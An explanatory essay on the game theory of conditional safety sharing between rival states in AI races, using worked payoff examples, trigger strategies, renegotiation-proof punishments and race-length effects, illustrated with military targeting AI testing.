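# Conditional safety sharing between rival states in repeated AI races

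## What is exchanged, and how repetition can enforce a bargain

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, states compete to build and field capable systems before their rivals do. Conditional safety sharing is an arrangement in which one state helps a rival make its AI systems safer, but only as long as the rival gives something in return. The help may be a testing method, a software tool, a design or a dataset. The rival may share its own safety methods or show restraint, which means holding back from a dangerous line of development or deployment, or keeping safety margins that slow it down. Rushing means pursuing the dangerous line, or cutting those margins, to gain speed.

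The United States and China have moved towards exchanges of this general kind. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to swap best practices for testing advanced models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his later account of an understanding on military AI.

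### A test that one state has and its rival lacks

Military target recognition shows what safety knowledge a state might have to offer. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a trial of an experimental program that looks for missiles in sensor data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reported that the program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Engineers call such a system brittle because it works within the narrow conditions of its training and fails outside them. Pentagon data published in 2024, and cited again by Air Force Times in 2026, showed that Maven, the Pentagon's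 targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

Suppose that State A has learned to catch this kind of failure before it fields a system, and that its rival, State B, has not. A has a library of test scenes with unusual angles, bad weather and decoys, a way to generate synthetic images where real ones are scarce, and a routine that compares the system's confidence with its actual hit rate. The general principle behind these tools is public. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) calls for test data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, with synthetic data to fill the gaps left by an adversary's concealment. Rivals have also discussed such principles. The Center for a New American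 Security (CNAS, 2024) described a document on testing military AI that came out of nearly two years of unofficial talks among academics and former officials from the United States, China, Russia and other countries. A's test library is worth much more than the principle, and A would give up more by sharing it. Handing it to B would be a safety transfer, in which one state gives another a method, tool, design or data that makes AI systems safer.

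A has a selfish reason to want B's systems safer. If B's software mistakes an airliner or one of A's patrol ships for an attacker, A suffers the loss and may retaliate before anyone in B has understood the mistake. Harm from a loss of control, in which a system acts in ways that its operators cannot correct or stop, could also spread beyond B's borders. In the formal model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), each state trades the safety of a new military technology against its performance in the race, and a disaster affects every state. The United States acted on a similar interest during the Cold War when it shared information about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses that case to argue that all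 sides have an incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend.

A also has reason to hesitate. The library that keeps B's software from firing on an airliner also helps it find A's missile launchers. Imbrie and Kania note in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019) that collaboration on safety can reduce accidents and miscalculation, but may also make machine learning more reliable and so let competitors deploy military systems more quickly and effectively. Some safety techniques improve performance directly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it more capable as well as better behaved. The same paper warns that cooperation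 can leak sensitive information. A set of missile images from many angles, for example, would reveal a lot to B about what A's sensors can see.

How much A loses depends on what B would have done without the help. If B would have fielded the brittle system anyway, A's library prevents some accidents and speeds B up very little. If B was waiting until the system worked, the library removes the reason for the delay. Imbrie and Kania leave open how sensitive particular countries are to safety and reliability when they field weapons, and this may well differ between armed forces and between weapons. A state that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces has a motive to attach conditions to its help.

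### Two kinds of condition

In a restraint-for-transfer arrangement, one state shares safety methods for as long as it sees the other show restraint. State A might send state B a new batch of test scenes each year while B keeps a human operator in charge of every strike. This arrangement suits a race with a clear leader and follower, because the leader has methods to offer and the follower can offer to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a similar exchange, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Those discoveries are not specifically safety methods, so the paper's results may not all apply to safety transfers.

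In a disclosure-for-disclosure arrangement, each state keeps sharing safety methods as long as the other does, but neither promises to slow down. A might send its library of unusual angles, and B might send a technique for spotting sensor data that an enemy has faked.

The parties must observe different things under the two forms. B knows whether A's test scenes have arrived, although it may wonder whether A held back the best ones. A finds it much harder to know whether B's operators really decide every strike, because that happens inside B's armed forces.

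### The payoffs of a single round

A small numerical example lets us compare these arrangements. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real programme.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value per round |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value of a transfer to the state that receives it | 3 |
| k | Cost of a transfer to the state that shares it | 2 |
| e | Benefit that returns to the sharer through lower shared risk | 1 |
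| c | Net cost of sharing, k − e | 1 |
| g | Cost of restraint to the restrained state | 1 |
| h | Value of that restraint to the other state | 4 |

The cost k covers the secrets and staff time the sharer gives up and the speed the rival gains. The benefit e is what the sharer gains when the rival's systems fail less often.

Game theorists call a single round of a repeated game the stage game. When states trade disclosure for disclosure, each can share or withhold in that round. If both share, each gains 3 from the other's disclosure and loses a net 1 from its own, which leaves 2. If only A shares, A loses 1 and B gains 3.

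| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

In the table, if B shares, A gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −1 by sharing. A does better by withholding in both cases, and so does B, so both withhold and get 0, although each would get 2 if both shared. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium (a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone) is for both to withhold.

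The dilemma arises only when e is smaller than k. If the drop in shared risk were worth 2.5 to A, more than the 2 it loses by making the transfer, A would give its library away whatever B did, and nobody would need a bargain. Conditional sharing is useful in the middle range, where A gains something from a safer rival but less than it loses by helping.

Restraint-for-transfer has the same structure, but the gains are unequal. When A transfers and B restrains itself, A loses 1 and receives 4, a net gain of 3, while B loses 1 and receives 3, a net gain of 2. If A stops transferring while B still restrains itself, A gets 4 and B gets −1. If B rushes while A still transfers, B gets 3 and A gets −1. Each side is again tempted to take what the other offers and give nothing.

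Some races have different payoffs, and a designer who assumes a prisoner's dilemma may be solving the wrong problem. Suppose that shared risk falls much further when both states test their systems than when only one does, since a mistake on either side can start the same crisis. Let e be 3 when both share and stay at 1 when only one does. Mutual sharing now gives each state 3 − 2 + 3 = 4, which beats the 3 from withholding while the other shares. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. It has two Nash equilibria, both sharing and both withholding. Neither state gains by withholding if the other shares, so the remaining obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. With these payoffs, A does better by sharing only if it thinks B is more likely than not to share.

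If the test library revealed so much about A's sensors that k were 5, the net cost would be 4, and mutual sharing would leave both states at −1, below the 0 they get by keeping their methods to themselves. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Threatening to stop sharing is useless here because both sides would be glad to stop. A game can be a Deadlock in a single round but not over a whole race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each per round, against 1 each if both choose the safe one. Over the full race, however, players who always choose the safe option expect 59, while players who never choose it expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin from accumulated risk. The unsafe pair does worse once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent. Two governments that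 disagree about that risk could therefore disagree about which game they are playing.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to entries in the payoff table. High shared gains raise the 2 for mutual sharing. Low exposure brings the −1 for sharing alone closer to zero. Low advantage from cheating shrinks the gap between the 3 for cheating and the 2 for mutual sharing, and high shared losses lower the 0 for mutual withholding. The fifth factor, trust, is the belief about whether the other side will cooperate, which decides the stag hunt. A negotiator can influence most of these directly, for instance by choosing to share a method that reveals little about the sharer's own weapons.

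### Why the bargain has to enforce itself

Two companies in the same dilemma could sign a contract, and either could sue if the other broke it. No court can compel a great power to hand over a test library or leave a weapon unfielded. States can sign a treaty, but each will keep it only as long as doing so serves its interests. A bargain is self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even without outside enforcement.

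Modern arms control was founded on the claim that rivals can find such bargains. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that potential enemies can have common interests in their military affairs and can reciprocate in pursuing them. *The Future of Arms Control*, from the same year, argues in game-theoretic terms that military preparations, and even war, are not zero-sum, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. In the running example, mutual sharing adds 4 to the joint total, while a one-sided transfer adds only 2. But a common interest does not remove the temptation to withhold. Players who expect to meet again can address this by making their next move depend on the other's last one. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) popularized this answer, and most later work on the subject builds on it.

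### What repetition changes

If A and B face the same choice every year, B can lose next year's transfer by withholding this year. How much that matters to B depends on its discount factor, δ. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. In the running example δ is 0.9, so a payoff of 2 counts as 1.8 today if it arrives next year and 1.62 if it arrives the year after. The discount factor is lower when a government cares less about the future or when the race may end soon, since a payoff that may never arrive is worth less.

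A state using a trigger strategy cooperates until a stated event occurs, then withdraws cooperation temporarily or permanently. Under the harshest version, the grim trigger, A shares every round until B withholds once, after which A withholds forever. B gains 1 in the round when it cheats (3 instead of 2) but gives up 2 in every later round, so cheating benefits B only if it gives later rounds very little weight.

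Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy in which A shares in the first round and then copies B's previous move. If B withholds once and wants to return to the bargain, it must share in a round when A is withholding and take the −1, after which A shares again. Tit-for-tat did better on average than its competitors in Axelrod's computer tournaments, where programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another. It is attractive to states because a rival can easily understand it and withholding once need not end the bargain.

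The general result behind these strategies is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved it for players who discount the future. Each player has a floor, the payoff it can secure even when the other player does its worst. In the disclosure example the floor is 0, because a state that receives nothing can always withhold in turn. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a two-player game without a last round, if the players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs above both floors can arise in equilibrium. They also require threats to be credible, meaning that the punisher must prefer to carry out the punishment when the time comes. For bargains that give both players more than a one-shot equilibrium,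 they credit an earlier and simpler proof to James Friedman, which uses the grim trigger: after any deviation, the players return to the one-shot equilibrium for good.

A small change in patience can have a large effect on cooperation. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, both players defect in every round whenever δ is below one half. When δ reaches one half, lasting cooperation becomes possible, along with many other outcomes.

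Mutual sharing in every round is an equilibrium for patient states, but so is never sharing, and so are some unequal deals. Suppose that A shares every round and B shares in two rounds out of three. A then averages 1 per round and B averages about 2.3. Both averages are above the floor of 0, so sufficiently patient states could sustain this arrangement too. A would still do better than with no bargain if B shared in more than one round in three. Repetition can therefore sustain many different bargains, and the states still have to agree on one.

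In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, while safety improves at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper concentrates on equilibria in which each firm considers only current capabilities and safety. In these equilibria, both firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can occur, much as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of mutual racing later can give both sides a reason for restraint now. The players are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. The model doesn't include sharing, but faster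 progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, which hints that sharing safety work and restraint could support each other.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the US-China race as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage, then finds that adding repeated play makes the competition worse. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds cumulative existential and systemic risks. This counts against treating repetition alone as a remedy, though it is consistent with the folk theorem, which shows that patient players can cooperate but not that they will.

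In the running example, payoffs also start afresh every round, but in real races the benefits of sharing can last. A targeting system that B has repaired with A's help stays repaired, so if A later stops sharing, B misses out only on the methods that A has not yet handed over.

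## Checking that the threat to stop sharing is credible

A's threat to stop sharing deters B only if B would lose more when sharing stops than it gains by cheating, and only if B believes that A would really stop. Simple algebra is enough to work out how much B would lose. It is harder to establish whether B would believe the threat, because A gets some of the benefit of the safety help it gives and so may not want to stop.

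### How patient each state has to be

Take disclosure for disclosure first, with both states playing the grim trigger. In a round of mutual sharing, each state receives v and pays the net cost c = k − e, so it keeps v − c, which is 2 in the running example. A stream of v − c in every round, with each round discounted by δ, is worth (v − c)/(1 − δ) today. A state that withholds gets v once and nothing afterwards. It therefore keeps sharing if

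(v − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ v.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives v − c ≥ v − δv. The v cancels, which leaves δv ≥ c, or

δ ≥ (k − e)/v.

The condition δv ≥ c means that what a state gives up by sharing today, c, is no more than the present value of the next delivery, δv. In the example, this requires δ to be at least 1/3. With δ at 0.9, keeping the bargain is worth 20 and breaking it is worth 3. This margin leaves room for bad estimates, since the value of a transfer could fall from 3 to about 1.1 before either state preferred to cheat.

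Restraint-for-transfer works differently if the follower moves first in each round. Suppose B restrains itself, A sees this, and A then sends the year's test scenes. B gives up g by restraining itself but gains v in the same round, and it receives nothing from A if it rushes. B is therefore willing to restrain itself if v ≥ g (here 3 ≥ 1), however impatient it is.

The temptation falls on A. By the time A has to pay, it has already enjoyed the restraint, worth h. Paying costs it c now and preserves a gain of h − c in every later round, so A pays if

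c ≤ δ(h − c)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying out gives c − δc ≤ δh − δc, so δ ≥ c/h. In the example this is 1/4, which is slightly easier to meet than the 1/3 for disclosure because A values B's restraint at 4 and a disclosure at 3.

If both states acted at the same moment, B could rush and still collect that round's transfer, so restraint would require some patience from B too (δ ≥ g/v, or 1/3). This requirement disappears if A shares only after it sees that B has held back. Assuming that A can see this is optimistic for anything that happens inside B's armed forces.

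### When withholding hurts the state that withholds

The argument so far assumes that A would carry out its threat. It might not, because stopping could also endanger A. Feaver and Niou (1996) pointed out in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* that denying countries access to critical materials makes it more likely that those who build weapons anyway will build unsafe arsenals. An accident with such an arsenal could harm the states that refused to help. Similarly, if A stops sending test scenes, its own aircraft and ships face a rival with worse software.

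In the algebra, e is the benefit that returns to the sharer. Whether A wants to stop depends on how e compares with k, the cost of sharing. Transfers fall into three classes, shown here with v fixed at 3.

| Class | Condition | Example | Net cost to the sharer | Payoff to each state if both share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | k < e | k = 2, e = 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Conditional | e < k < e + v | k = 2, e = 1 | 1 | 2 |
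| Wasteful | k > e + v | k = 5, e = 1 | 4 | −1 |

**Unconditional transfers.** When e is 2.5, A gets 0.5 from sharing alone, so both states share in every round without any agreement. This is a good outcome if they want only disclosure from each other.

Because A has an interest in B's safety, B knows that A will share the library whatever B does. The threat to stop sharing therefore doesn't restrain B. B gets 3 by rushing and 2 by holding back, so it rushes. A ends up with 0.5 per round, when the bargain would have given it 4.5.

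A's threat to stop sharing is weak in this case, but not empty. Suppose A believes that if it gives in once, B will never restrain itself again. Giving in is then worth 0.5 per round, or 5 in total at δ = 0.9. If A instead withholds for one round and B returns to restraint in the next, A gets 0 now and 4.5 in every later round, worth about 40 today. With that belief, A will withhold. The threat is still weak because both governments would be better off if A sent the library at once and they started afresh.

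**Conditional transfers.** When k lies between e and e + v, the states are in the prisoner's dilemma. A state that stops sharing saves money and keeps its secrets, so its threat to stop is credible, and the patience conditions above apply.

Following advice to share only low-risk material can take a transfer out of this class. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States might do better to work with China on risk management protocols and incident reporting than on technical matters. Those subjects have a low k. A low k is a good reason to share them, but it also makes e more likely to exceed k, in which case sharing them cannot be used to induce restraint.

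A higher e, which means greater shared danger, has a similar double effect. As e rises towards k, mutual disclosure requires less patience. At e = 1.9 the condition is δ ≥ 0.03, which almost any government meets. Securing restraint with the same method also gets easier until e passes k, when it suddenly becomes much harder.

A negotiator who has to place a real transfer in one of these classes will probably know k better than e, because the sharer can estimate what it gives up, such as the sensor data that the images reveal, while e depends on how B uses the help. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy technologies before learning how to minimise their risks. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Safety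 help that also closed the gap might therefore bring a dangerous system into use sooner. If B responds to better testing by fielding its targeting software in more places, e might be close to zero. If A's own danger rises by 1 as a result, e is −1, the net cost of sharing is 3, and mutual disclosure gives both states a net payoff of zero. If e is below −1, the transfer is wasteful.

A transfer is wasteful when k exceeds e + v, because the sharer loses more than the receiver gains. The exchange is then a Deadlock. A state could still make such a transfer in exchange for something else, such as restraint. If k is 4.5 and e is 1, A's net loss is 3.5. B's restraint is worth 4 to A, so A still gains 0.5, but it now needs a discount factor of at least 0.875, just below the running value of 0.9.

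Cash would be cheaper than sharing knowledge, because A could give B something worth 3 at a cost of 3. But *The IAEA Solution* gives a reason why money may fail where knowledge works. After receiving a lump sum, the follower can go back to racing. With yearly payments, the leader no longer needs to pay once it is so far ahead that the follower cannot race effectively. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. In the paper's model, shared technical discoveries avoid this problem because they keep the follower able to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour its side.

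That argument applies only partly to safety methods, because it depends on the shared knowledge keeping the follower, B, competitive. If A shared a library that did little besides prevent accidents, B would still fall behind, and A might stop sending it once A was far enough ahead. The safety methods that best preserve B's threat to resume racing also improve B's capabilities, and A is most reluctant to share those.

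### Whether both sides would rather forgive

Game theorists consider a threat credible if it is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would want to depart on its own at any point in the game, even after somebody has cheated. The threat "if you withhold, I will never share again" meets this standard when k exceeds e. In that case, if B is going to withhold in every round whatever A does today, A can do no better than to withhold as well, so mutual withholding is an equilibrium of the single round. Modica's (2025) lecture notes show that repeating such an equilibrium is always subgame perfect. When e exceeds k, the threat is not credible, because A would get 0.5 by sharing with a rival that never shares and 0 by carrying out the threat.

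Subgame perfection ensures only that neither state would gain by abandoning the punishment alone. The two states could still agree to abandon it together. Suppose B withholds once, and the grim trigger then gives both states 0 in every later round. If B proposes a return to sharing, which would give each state 2 per round, A gains by agreeing. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that players who can talk after a violation are unlikely to carry out a punishment that hurts them both. But if B expects to be forgiven, it has no reason to keep sharing, and the agreement fails from the start.

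Farrell and Maskin therefore proposed a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leads to a course of play that both players like less than another course in the same equilibrium. The grim trigger fails because its punishment gives each player 0, while its normal phase gives each player 2.

The bargain can survive with a different punishment. One of Farrell and Maskin's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the disclosure game used here. The punishment that works compensates the victim. After B withholds, B has to share for one round while A withholds, and then both go back to sharing. B gets −1 in that round and A gets 3. A would get only 2 by forgiving B at once, so A would reject an offer to skip the punishment.

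This milder punishment deters cheating just as well. If B cheats, it gains 1 today (3 instead of 2) and loses 3 in the next round (−1 instead of 2). B has no reason to cheat if 3δ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1/3, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. B must also be willing to accept its punishment. If it refuses, it gains 1 today (0 instead of −1), but it is punished in the next round instead and loses 3 then, so the condition is again δ ≥ 1/3.

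The match reflects a general result. Farrell and Maskin's reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), reports that requiring renegotiation-proofness does not change the range of discount factors that can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Early notes by one of the two had claimed otherwise. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) corrected them by showing that patient players can sustain any outcome above their floors with punishments from which the punisher always profits. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon's *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019) found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The one-round punishment above does not depend on that proof, since its arithmetic can be checked directly.

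For conditional transfers, then, the objection mostly rules out a badly chosen punishment. One remaining difficulty is that B might offer A something extra, such as another dataset, to resume sharing at once. A would accept anything worth more than 1, and B would give up to 3 to avoid the lost round. If A bargains poorly and settles for 1, that loss counts for only 0.9 when B decides whether to cheat, which is less than the 1 B gains by cheating. To deter B, A has to hold out for at least about 1.1.

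The other difficulty is political, because a government that sends its methods for a year and gets nothing back is in effect admitting a violation, and it may prefer to let the arrangement end. The problem is worse under restraint-for-transfer, where a leader that withholds the transfer is punished by having to send it while the follower rushes. In theory the follower gains from this and will not end the punishment early. But the punishment is a year of the dangerous conduct that the bargain was supposed to prevent, and some kinds of rushing cannot be undone afterward.

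The objection matters most where e exceeds k and A wants restraint. With e at 2.5, the bargain gives A 4.5 per round, which is the most that A can get in any round. Every punishment that leaves B worse off therefore leaves A worse off too, so A would always be willing to call it off. However firmly A has promised to stop sharing, both governments will want to start again at once, and B can foresee this. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* explores a solution that treats an offer to forgive as a move in the game, penalizing the side that makes it and rewarding the side that refuses. Two rivals could in theory adopt such a norm, but they would have to follow it when both most wanted to drop it. It seems simpler for A to share unconditionally what it would share anyway, and to offer methods it would prefer to keep in exchange for B's restraint.

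### What a state can still withhold

When A stops sharing, B keeps whatever it has already received, and A can only refuse to send more. The algebra so far does not reflect this, because in it each round's benefit vanishes when sharing stops.

Suppose that a share s of the yearly benefit v stays with B after A stops. A cheating B then gets v now and sv in every later round, where before it got nothing. Repeating the earlier steps with this change gives

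δ ≥ (k − e)/(v(1 − s)).

If B would keep half the benefit after A stopped sharing, the example's threshold for δ rises from 1/3 to 2/3. At a δ of 0.9, the bargain fails if B would keep more than about 63 percent, and above two thirds no amount of patience is enough. A single paper that explains a method completely has an s close to 1, so A gets no leverage from it once it is sent.

Permanence also makes the threat easier to carry out. Last year's scenes will keep preventing accidents, so by stopping, A gives up only the extra safety that the next shipment would have brought. For the same reason, B has less reason to care about the threat.

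This favours sharing services over documents. Test scenes go out of date as enemies change their decoys and sensors change, so B would need a new batch from A each year. B would also depend on A for updates to a testing tool and for engineers who help its staff work out why a system failed. A could even keep the whole library of scenes and score the answers that B's system gives. B would then have almost nothing if A stopped, and A's images would be less exposed. But B would be showing a military rival where its software goes wrong, and it might well refuse. A could also hold something back by sharing a method in instalments.

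Services also have drawbacks. They tie up skilled staff and put each side's experts in regular contact, which raises k. B can also anticipate its dependence and start building its own library, which lowers v over time.

China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing together ten years ago. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts still meet at the centre (NTI, 2026). So states do stop cooperating on safety, even where they share an interest in it. But NTI attributes the breakdown here to general rivalry, not to a breach by either side, and a stop of that kind does not deter breaches. If B expects sharing to end whenever relations worsen, it has little reason to keep its side of the bargain. The end of official engagement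 also left the building in China, where a Chinese state body runs it.

### Questions to ask about a proposed transfer

Someone judging a particular method, tool or dataset would want answers to these questions before attaching a condition to it.

- **What will the rival do without it?** The answer goes a long way towards settling how k compares with e, and so which class the transfer belongs to.
- **Would the sharer still send it the day after a violation?** If officials in A say yes, they should not offer it as payment for restraint.
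- **Could the rival get it elsewhere?** In the formulas, v is what B gains over its next best source. A published method, or a third country willing to supply it, can bring v close to zero.
- **How much would the rival keep if the supply stopped tomorrow?** The engineers who built the tool are probably the best judges of this, and they should also say how quickly the remainder would go out of date.
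- **Who gains while sharing is suspended?** If both sides lose, they will probably forgive early. The terms should then require the violator to deliver something first.
- **What else could end the supply?** A budget cut or an unrelated quarrel has the same effect on B as a punishment, except that B could have done nothing to avoid it.

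## Checking that the race lasts long enough for reciprocity to work

The patience conditions for both bargains assume that another round is likely to follow, which may not be true in an AI race. One state may pull so far ahead that it no longer needs anything from the other, or an accident or a war may end the competition. A state that expects any of these soon has little to lose by cheating, and a large prize for finishing first gives it a separate reason to cheat.

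### A known end and an uncertain one

Suppose A and B both know that their disclosure bargain will run for exactly ten years. In year ten there is no later delivery to lose, so each state does better by withholding. Both can foresee this. In year nine, each knows that the other will withhold in year ten whatever happens, so each does better by withholding in year nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the bargain never starts, even though it would have given each state a payoff of 2 a year for ten years. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

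A deal in which B holds back in exchange for a transfer from A unravels in the same way. In year ten, A has no reason to make the transfer once B has held back, so B rushes, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. This argument requires the last round to be a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, both states can still share in that round, and unconditional transfers also survive.

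An uncertain end changes the result. Let q be the chance that the race ends after any given round, and let β be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff if the race goes on. Next year's payoff arrives only with probability 1 − q, so

δ = β(1 − q).

If β is 0.95 and q is 0.2, δ is 0.76. The race lasts five rounds on average, but after each round there is an 80 percent chance of another. Because the states never know which round will be the last, they can't use backward induction. With the same β, the δ of 0.9 used until now corresponds to a q of about 5 percent.

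The table applies this to three of the transfers already discussed, with β fixed at 0.95.

| Chance that the race ends after a round (q) | δ | Basic disclosure (needs 0.33) | Disclosure where B keeps half the benefit (needs 0.67) | Costly transfer for restraint, k = 4.5 (needs 0.875) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | holds | holds | holds |
| 20% | 0.76 | holds | holds | fails |
| 35% | 0.62 | holds | fails | fails |
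| 70% | 0.29 | fails | fails | fails |

The basic disclosure bargain fails only when q exceeds about 65 percent. Transfers that reveal a lot, or that keep their value after sharing stops, need a longer race.

Sharing can break down even if neither state knows exactly when the race will end. Suppose both expect q to stay at 20 percent for eight years and then rise to 70 percent for good, perhaps because a decisive system will then be within reach. From year nine, δ would be below one third and neither would share. Both know this today, so neither has a reason to share in year eight, and therefore none in year seven, and so on back to the present. Sharing can last only if the states don't both know of a date after which the future will matter too little to them to sustain it.

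### A prize for winning

Until now B's only gain from rushing has been the cost of restraint that it avoids, g. Now let the winner of the race receive a prize worth P, and let each round of rushing raise B's chance of winning by s. (Here s is a probability, not the share of a benefit that B keeps after sharing stops.) A round of rushing is then worth an extra sP to B on average. If B moves first and A sends the test scenes only after seeing that B has held back, B gets v − g by holding back and sP by rushing. B therefore restrains itself only if

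v ≥ g + sP.

With v at 3, g at 1 and s at 0.05, the bargain breaks once the prize P exceeds 40, which equals twenty years of B's undiscounted net gain from the arrangement. A government that expects the winner to enjoy lasting military superiority would probably value winning far more highly than that.

This condition does not depend on the discount factor. If B rushes in every round, it gets sP each time instead of v − g, so the comparison is the same over one year or fifty. A more patient B is no easier to keep from rushing, and a harsher trigger strategy doesn't help, because A's worst punishment is to send nothing. A can only offer something more valuable or find a way to lower s or P.

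If both states act at the same moment, B can also collect one transfer while it rushes. The condition then becomes δv ≥ g + sP. With δ = 0.76, B would break the bargain for any prize above about 26.

The prize affects A as well. Suppose the test library improves B's weapons enough to raise B's chance of winning by one percentage point and lower A's by the same amount. If P is 40, A loses another 0.4 by sending it. A's net loss rises from 1 to 1.4, and the lowest δ at which A would still send the library in exchange for restraint rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Trading disclosure for disclosure has an advantage when the prize is large, because it does not require either state to slow down. A large prize threatens it only if the disclosed methods speed up the rival.

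As the end of the race approaches, q and s probably rise together. With fewer rounds left to decide the outcome, each round of rushing counts for more. If s doubles to 0.1, the largest prize that B would forgo halves to 20.

### Near and distant races in Han's models

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied how the length of a race affects the value of reciprocity. Two developers race towards supremacy in some field of AI over a number of steps. At each step, a developer can follow safety precautions, at a cost of 1, or ignore them and move 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market benefit of 4 per step in proportion to their speed. If both are safe, each receives 2 and keeps 1 after the cost of safety. If only one is safe, it receives 1.6 and keeps 0.6, while the fast one receives 2.4.

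| Payoff per step | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The first developer to finish also receives a prize of 10,000, which developers split if they tie. But an unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its payoff, and the chance of a setback grows with the share of steps on which it ignored safety. There may also be a chance at each step that others detect unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing from that step.

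The paper uses evolutionary game theory. Players are always safe, always unsafe, or play tit-for-tat, which the paper calls the conditional strategy. In a population of 100, players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own and occasionally try another at random. The calculation gives the share of time each strategy prevails in the long run. It models imitation within a population, which is quite different from two governments calculating their best replies to each other.

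When supremacy is near, speed matters most. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, compared with a market benefit of 4. If always ignoring safety carries a setback risk above one third, two developers would both be better off if both acted safely. But safe behaviour spreads only if that risk exceeds about 78 percent. Between these two values is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where unsafe play takes over although everyone would gain from safety. Neither boundary moves when they add the conditional strategy to the population.

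Copying the rival fails here. A conditional player is safe in the first step, so an always-unsafe rival gains half a step on it. The conditional player retaliates from the second step on, but both then move at the same speed, so it never closes the gap and the rival takes the entire prize.

In calculations for a race of a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, so the players care more about the market benefit. Safe and conditional players then prevail over a wide range of risks. Reciprocity helps most where detection is weak. With no detection at all, the model's formulas imply that the always-safe strategy is favored over the always-unsafe one only if the setback risk is above about 64 percent, while the conditional strategy is favored above 25 percent. If others detect unsafe work half the time, the always-safe strategy does better than the conditional one, because a safe developer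 takes the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is caught.

Some features of the model limit how well it applies to two rival states. In the main version, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. In the paper's supplement, it can hurt the safe player too. This barely changes the near race, but in the distant race without detection the conditional strategy needs a setback risk of 50 percent instead of 25, because being careful no longer protects a player from a reckless rival. More competitors also make the problem worse. With five developers in a near race, the 78 percent boundary rises to 94 percent, which matters if a third state stays outside a bilateral bargain. The paper also concludes that in long races with low risk, society may gain from more risk-taking, whether or not the setback is shared. But it measures society's gain by the developers' average payoff, which leaves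 out harm to anyone outside the race, so the conclusion would not apply to a targeting system that might start a war.

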